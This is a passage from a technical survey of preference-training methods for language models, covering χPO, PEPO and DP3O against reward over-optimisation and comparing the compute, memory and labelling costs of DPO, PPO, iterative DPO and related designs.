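The other limit in P²O is its penalty for moving away from the reference model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak for this purpose because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. They propose the χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence), which grows with the ratio itself:

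$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

Two policies discussed earlier have nearly the same KL divergence from the reference model but very different χ² divergences:

| Change from the reference model | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equally likely responses rises to 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.107 |
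| One response rises from one in ten million to one in a hundred | 0.105 | 500 |

The second change is much riskier with an imperfect reward model. Suppose it overrates that rare response by 10. On the reference model's own responses, its mean squared error from this mistake is only 0.00001. If the response appears 1% of the time instead, the average predicted reward rises by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty is only about 0.01, so the false gain outweighs it. The χ² penalty is 50, far more than the gain.

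The same holds for any reward model. The average error on the policy's responses is at most

$$\sqrt{C_\pi \times \text{mean squared error on the reference model's responses}}, \qquad C_\pi = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

$C_\pi$ measures coverage as the average probability ratio over the policy's own responses. For the rare response, the formula gives 0.1, which equals the false gain in the example. Unlike a KL penalty, a penalty on the χ² divergence therefore directly limits how much the policy can gain from errors in the reward model.

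### χPO

Huang and colleagues turn this penalty into a small change to DPO. With $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each response, their χPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z^+) - \beta\,\phi(z^-)\big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

DPO uses $\log z$ alone. Keeping the logarithm adds a KL penalty to the χ² one, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy's probabilities, as in the derivation of DPO. The full method also clips the margin to a range set by the largest possible reward.

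The extra term matters most for responses whose probability rises sharply. Suppose an extremely rare response has a reward 1 higher than every other response, and let $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy under a KL penalty makes it about 22,000 times as likely, but the best policy under χPO makes it only about 9 times as likely. This is good protection if the high reward is a mistake, but it gives up most of the possible improvement if the reward is correct. Only a new judgement of the response could show whether the reward is correct.

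χPO's guarantee reflects this. If $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi^\star$ is any policy chosen for comparison, the gap in average true reward with $n$ preference pairs is at most about

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $V_{\max}$ bounds the implicit margins, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. χPO's guarantee depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coverage of any candidate. Huang and colleagues constructed an example in which DPO's error shrinks only as $1/\log n$ for any choice of $\beta$, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. With a million pairs and ignoring constants, these rates give errors of about 0.07 for DPO and 0.001 for χPO.

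The guarantee is much weaker for a target that the data cover poorly. Matching the second policy in the table above takes about 825 times as many pairs as matching the first. The proof assumes that the reference model wrote the pairs, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that some candidate policy is optimal for the new objective. To reach the stated bound, developers would have to set $\beta$ according to $C_{\pi^\star}$, which they do not know.

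Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with three runs per setting. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors of between 0.2 and 3.9 points:

| Method | $\beta$ | One pass over the data | Two passes | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | 0.05 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 55.8 | 50.3 | 38.0 |
| χPO | 0.005 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | 0.005 | 14.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

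With a weak penalty and four passes, DPO failed almost completely, while χPO still won about half of its comparisons. This is better evidence for safe reuse than P²O's because it comes from judging the summaries the models wrote. But both methods did best with the stronger penalty and a single pass, and they performed about equally well there. χPO made repeated training much less harmful, but the extra passes did not improve its results.

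### Pairs written by other models

Public preference datasets often contain responses from several models, and χPO's guarantee does not apply to such data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose PEPO for this case in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They note that limits such as TR-DPO's can help in practice but do not provably prevent over-optimisation.

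PEPO divides the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest one assigned by any of these policies, after a correction for each prompt. If three policies give a response probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the final policy uses 0.1 before rescaling. A response can therefore become likely only if every policy gives it a high enough probability.

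Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons and χPO won 70.7%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off if it combined enough policies. PEPO's formal guarantee covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, with a separate probability for each, so it doesn't account for how a language model generalises between similar responses.

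Agreement between policies also protects only against errors they don't share. In the burn example, the policy came to recommend ice because its internal feature for coldness linked ice to water. Policies trained on different pairs that all prefer water to butter could share that feature and all come to recommend ice, so even the lowest of their probabilities for ice would be high. Only a new comparison that includes ice would correct them.

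## What each design costs in sampling, labels and computation

A new comparison requires a policy to generate the responses, a person or model to judge them, and more training. The designs differ in how much of each they need, and the one that needs the least computation isn't always the fastest or the cheapest.

### Counting operations

A language model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations to process or generate one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training on a token takes about $6N$, because computing the gradient takes another $4N$. To compare the designs, suppose that every model has $N$ parameters, every response has $T$ tokens, and processing prompts takes no computation. Generating or scoring a response then takes $2NT$ operations, and training on it takes $6NT$.

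For each prompt, offline DPO trains on two responses, which takes $12NT$ of computation. The reference model also computes the probability of both, which adds $4NT$, for a total of $16NT$. If developers store those probabilities, every later pass or experiment on the same pairs takes only $12NT$.

Iterative DPO with eight samples uses $16NT$ of compute to generate them and $16NT$ to score them. Training uses only the best and worst samples, a quarter of the generated text, and takes another $16NT$, as in offline DPO. The total is $48NT$.

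With one response per prompt, PPO uses $2NT$ to generate the response. The reward, reference and value models then each process it once, which adds $6NT$. Each training pass updates both the policy and the value model and takes $12NT$, so four passes take $48NT$ and bring the total to $56NT$. Recomputing the snapshot's probabilities in the trainer, instead of saving them during sampling, would add $2NT$.

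P²O with three inner steps trains on each pair three times in a row, which takes $36NT$. Computing the reference probabilities once adds $4NT$. The snapshot's probabilities need no extra computation because the snapshot is identical to the policy at the first step. The total is $40NT$, assuming that the KL penalty uses only the stored responses. Software that recomputed the reference and snapshot probabilities at every step, as Liu and colleagues' printed algorithm does, would need $60NT$.

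| Design | Generating | Scoring and other reading | Training | Total ($NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, reference probabilities stored | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| DPO | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| P²O, three inner steps | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Iterative DPO, eight samples | 16 | 20 | 12 | 48 |
| PPO, one response, four passes | 2 | 6 | 48 | 56 |

One pass of P²O takes as much computation as three passes of DPO. Under Liu and colleagues' convergence theorem, $K$ inner steps can reduce the number of mini-batches by a factor of $K$, but each mini-batch then takes $K$ times as much computation. At best, P²O therefore needs fewer preference pairs for the same computation. All methods in the P²O experiments made two passes over the data, so P²O appears to have taken three times as many training steps as DPO. By this count, P²O used $76NT$ per pair and DPO used $28NT$, for an average accuracy gain of 0.7 points.

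### When the order changes

The ranking of iterative DPO and PPO depends on settings that developers choose. With $n$ samples per prompt and one training pass, iterative DPO costs $(4n + 16)NT$. With one response and $p$ passes, PPO costs $(8 + 12p)NT$:

| Iterative DPO: samples per prompt | Cost ($NT$) | PPO: passes | Cost ($NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| 8 | 48 | 4 | 56 |
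| 16 | 80 | 8 | 104 |

PPO with a single pass uses less compute per prompt than even the smallest version of iterative DPO. But PPO trains on one response per prompt and iterative DPO trains on two, so PPO uses more compute per trained response, at $20NT$ compared with $12NT$. GRPO has no value model and also uses $12NT$ per response with one pass, but it needs a group of responses to each prompt, and a group of eight uses $96NT$.

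The size of the labeller can affect total compute more than any of these settings. If a labeller with 70 billion parameters scores eight responses from a policy with 8 billion, the compute for scoring rises from $16NT$ to $140NT$, and the total for iterative DPO is $172NT$. Sampling two responses instead of eight would then save far more compute than any change to the training.

Long prompts also add computation, especially when software processes the same prompt again for every response. *Periodic Asynchrony* avoids this repetition by placing several responses after one copy of the prompt and masking attention between them. With a 1,000-token prompt and eight 300-token responses, this reduces the total processed from 10,400 tokens to 3,400. A DPO pair with the same lengths would go from 2,600 tokens to 1,600.

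### Why generation takes longer than the count suggests

A model can process all the tokens of an existing response at once, but it has to generate a new response one token at a time. For each new token, the processor must read all the model's weights from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight occupies 16 gigabytes. A processor that reads 3 terabytes per second takes about 5.3 milliseconds to read the weights, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds at $10^{15}$ operations per second. A processor generating a single response therefore spends about 0.3% of its time on arithmetic.

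Generating many responses together helps because the processor reads the weights once for all of them at each step. In this example, about 330 responses at once would keep the processor busy. However, each unfinished response takes up its own memory, and fewer remain as the shorter ones end. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest 1% of responses in its mathematics data were more than ten times the median length. If 63 responses have 300 tokens and one has 3,000, the batch takes as long as the longest response, and on average only 11% of its places are in use.

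Hu and colleagues cite earlier systems in which generation took 50–80% of each training step. In a GRPO step where a program checks the answers, generation accounts for only a fifth of the operations, $2NT$ out of $10NT$. For it to take 50–80% of the time, each operation in generation would have to take 4 to 16 times as long as one elsewhere. Applying the same penalty to the other designs changes their order. The table gives their costs in units of the time that $NT$ operations take in training:

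| Design | No penalty | Generation 4 times slower | Generation 16 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| P²O, three inner steps | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| PPO, one response, four passes | 56 | 62 | 86 |
| Iterative DPO, eight samples | 48 | 96 | 288 |

Iterative DPO becomes slower than PPO once generation is about 1.6 times slower per operation. But generation should slow down less in iterative DPO than in PPO, because PPO has to finish each batch of responses before it can update the policy and start the next. Iterative DPO generates a whole round with the same weights (160,000 responses in the recipe of Dong and colleagues), so new responses can start as others finish until the end of the round. Chat replies also vary less in length than solutions to mathematics problems, which reduces the time either design spends waiting for the longest responses.

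### Overlapping generation and training

The simplest way to save time is to generate and train simultaneously on separate processors. If the two take times $T_g$ and $T_t$, a step then lasts as long as the slower one, so the speed-up is at most

$$\frac{T_g + T_t}{\max(T_g, T_t)} \le 2.$$

Overlapping generation with training can at most double the speed of a step, and does so only when the two take equal time. If generation takes 80% of a step, overlapping them makes the step only 1.25 times as fast. The system in *Periodic Asynchrony*, which trains only on responses from the latest weights, usually runs four copies of the generating program for each copy of the trainer to balance the two times.

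Overlapping the two stages raised throughput by a factor of 1.92 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.00 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with the same system without overlap. In two settings with a 32-billion-parameter model, the factors were 1.28 and 1.66. These gains required no stale samples, so a comparison between fresh and delayed sampling should use an overlapped system as the baseline. Otherwise, a saving attributed to delay may have been available without it.

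Allowing some stale samples also removes the wait for the longest responses. Hu and colleagues run several versions of the policy at once. Each response finishes on the version that began it, while new responses start on the latest version. The system moves processors from old versions to new ones as the old responses finish, and it limits staleness by capping the number of active versions. With a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 processors, total throughput was 2.12 times that of a synchronous system, and the training reward ended at about the same level. Moving the processors is essential, because without it generation with a 560-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as long as in the synchronous system.

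In production, on 4,096 processors, generation with a model of similar size was 3.6 times as fast for mathematics and 6.2 times as fast for agentic tasks. The whole step speeds up less because training takes as long as before. If generation took 60% of a step and became 6.2 times as fast, the step would be about twice as fast.

### Memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In the number formats that *Periodic Asynchrony* lists, each parameter of a trained model needs 2 bytes for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes. For models with 8 billion parameters, that is 112 gigabytes for each trained model and 16 for each frozen one:

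| Design | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, reference probabilities stored | Policy | None | 112 |
| DPO, P²O or a round of iterative DPO | Policy | Reference | 128 |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 144 |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 256 |

P²O needs no third model if the system saves the snapshot's two probabilities for each pair. Iterative DPO also uses a reward model, but not while the policy is training, so a developer can run sampling, scoring and training one after another on the same machines. PPO and GRPO need all their models at every step, and a separate inference engine adds another copy of the policy. The table leaves out the memory for intermediate results, which grows with the length and number of responses. Some systems also keep a more precise copy of the weights, which takes 4 more bytes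 per parameter.

The value model accounts for most of the difference in computation between PPO and GRPO, which is one reason methods without a value model appeal to developers with limited hardware.

### The price of a judgement

According to Lambert, a human preference label costs from about \$1 to more than \$10 in 2026, while a judgement by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Dong and colleagues' recipe used 60,000 prompts over three rounds of iterative DPO. Comparing two responses to each prompt would cost from about \$60,000 to more than \$600,000 with human labellers and less than \$600 with an AI judge. Finding the best and worst of eight responses can take ten comparisons, so human labels for the full recipe could cost ten times as much.

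Computation costs much less than human labels for an 8-billion-parameter model. With 300-token responses, the $48NT$ operations that iterative DPO uses on each prompt take about 0.3 seconds on a processor that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second. At \$3 an hour, that is \$0.00024 per prompt, or about \$0.0014 with the largest generation penalty above. Even the cheapest human label would cost about 700 times as much. For a model of this size, halving the number of human labels therefore saves more money than halving computing time.

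Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as the final runs. The team behind Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, ran thousands of experiments and evaluations at the 7-billion-parameter scale. This much experimentation favours designs that can reuse labels. A developer can use the same fixed pairs in every DPO experiment, and the same reward model can score samples in every PPO experiment. But if people label each round of iterative DPO, any change to an early round produces a different policy, whose responses need new labels. Few developers could afford enough labels to tune iterative DPO this way.

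AI judges remove most of the expense of human labelling, but Lambert warns that their labels are consistent but biased, whereas human labels are noisier and less biased. Averaging over more labels reduces noise but not bias.

### Using a reward model without new samples

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) try to get part of the benefit of iterative DPO with fewer resources. They point out that, besides new samples, iterative DPO usually has a separate reward model, which offline DPO lacks. Their method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the stored pairs and then uses it to soften the labels on the same pairs.

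DPO treats every recorded preference as certain. In DP3O, the reward model first estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the preferred response would win. The policy then trains towards

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label. The strength of the update is $\beta\,(q - \sigma(\text{margin}))$. If the reward model gives the preferred response a 70% chance of winning and $\alpha = 0$, training on that pair stops at a margin of 0.85 and reverses beyond it. DPO would keep widening the margin. DP3O therefore also limits how far a single uncertain pair can push the policy, although responses outside the pairs remain unconstrained.

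Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, using a larger reward model as the true judge. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds with eight samples per prompt and a third of the prompts in each round. All the runs used four A6000 graphics processors:

| Method | Wins against the fine-tuned model (%) | Wins against the dataset's preferred responses (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
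| DPO | 78.6 | 47.9 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.7 | 53.2 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3 | 61.1 | 2.67 |

The paper describes DP3O as matching iterative DPO, but DP3O's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was about eight percentage points lower. On the average of the two win rates, DP3O achieved half of iterative DPO's improvement over offline DPO, and it took 36% of the time that iterative DPO added to offline DPO. Stopping iterative DPO early would not have been a good alternative, because after two rounds it was still slightly worse than offline DPO.

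These timings also give a rough check on the operation counts. Training the reward model takes $12NT$ operations per pair and scoring the stored responses takes $4NT$, so DP3O should need $32NT$, twice as many as DPO. It took 1.7 times as long. Iterative DPO should need $60NT$ including the reward model's training, 3.75 times as many as DPO, and it took 2.9 times as long. Fixed overheads, such as loading the models, may have narrowed the gaps. There is no sign that generation was much slower than its operation count implies, which fits the expectation that sampling a whole round at once uses the hardware efficiently.

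The reward model contributed less in the experiments than Zhang and colleagues claim. The choice of labeller does matter, since iterative DPO's average win rate was 72.7% when the separate reward model labelled the new responses and 66.8% when the policy's own implicit rewards did. But with DP3O's soft labels, the average rose from 68.0% on stored pairs to 74.3% on new samples, so new samples helped even when the kind of label stayed the same.

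DP3O, which uses fewer resources than iterative DPO, scored higher when labels were poor. With 30% of the original labels swapped, DP3O averaged 59.6%, iterative DPO 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. With 45% swapped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while DP3O scored 39.9% and offline DPO 37.6%. A reward model trained on these labels makes many mistakes. Iterative DPO treats each of the reward model's choices as certain, while DP3O also uses the model's uncertainty.

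With larger models, DP3O improved modestly on DPO. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, it scored 17.6% against DPO's 15.1% with Mistral-7B, and 19.3% against 18.2% with Llama-3-8B. The DPO scores came from an earlier publication.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A method that scores better but uses more resources is not necessarily the best use of those resources. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence rather than equal computation. Zhang and colleagues held the number of prompts fixed, so iterative DPO trained for almost three times as long as offline DPO. By the count above, offline DPO could have trained on three times as many stored pairs with the same computation, if those pairs had been available.

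Rashidinejad and Tian compared three rounds with a single run on the same prompts, which is closer to a fair test. Both required about the same amount of sampling, scoring and training, and the single run did about as well or better.

Sampling and scoring eight responses takes $32NT$ of compute whichever policy writes them, so moving from the initial model's responses to the latest policy's adds almost no computation. However, sampling new responses each round adds waiting, because each round has to finish before the next can begin, and developers lose a dataset they could reuse in other experiments. Human labelling lengthens the wait and makes the lost dataset more expensive to replace.

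### What developers do

Recent training recipes often use fixed preference pairs and spend much more computation on sampling in a later stage. Lambert describes a change in where the pairs come from. Tülu 3, from November 2024, was trained with DPO on about a million pairs, including some responses from the model itself. In 2025, Ai2's Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 instead took the preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses. This saves the expense of a judge to compare the responses, because the developer can assume that the larger model's is better.

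The Olmo 3 report, which Lambert quotes, gives the computation for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Stage | Data | Time and processors |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed answers | 36 hours for four parallel runs, each on 256 processors |
| DPO | Fixed pairs | About 18 hours to try the full set of learning rates, with 64 processors per run |
| Reinforcement learning | New samples throughout | About 5 days |
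| Extended reinforcement learning, for Olmo 3.1 | New samples throughout | 21 more days on 224 processors |

The extension alone took about 113,000 processor-hours. The DPO stage took about 1,150 if its runs followed one another, or 4,600 if four ran at once, as in supervised fine-tuning. A preference stage on fixed pairs can therefore be a small part of the budget. However, these figures don't compare two ways to learn preferences, because the reinforcement learning relied mainly on answers that a program could check.

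Other developers also sample during preference training. Lambert lists several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which were trained by online RLHF on a mix of human and AI judgements. DeepSeek R1's last training stage combined reward models for general preferences with problems whose answers can be checked.

Several 2026 recipes, including those for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, end by training the final model on its own responses, with separate specialist models providing target probabilities for each token. If the specialist is the same size as the final model, generating a response, scoring it with the specialist and training on it takes about $10NT$ of computation. This stage uses fresh samples without needing a reward model or new preference labels, but the developers must first train the specialists, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for the other two.
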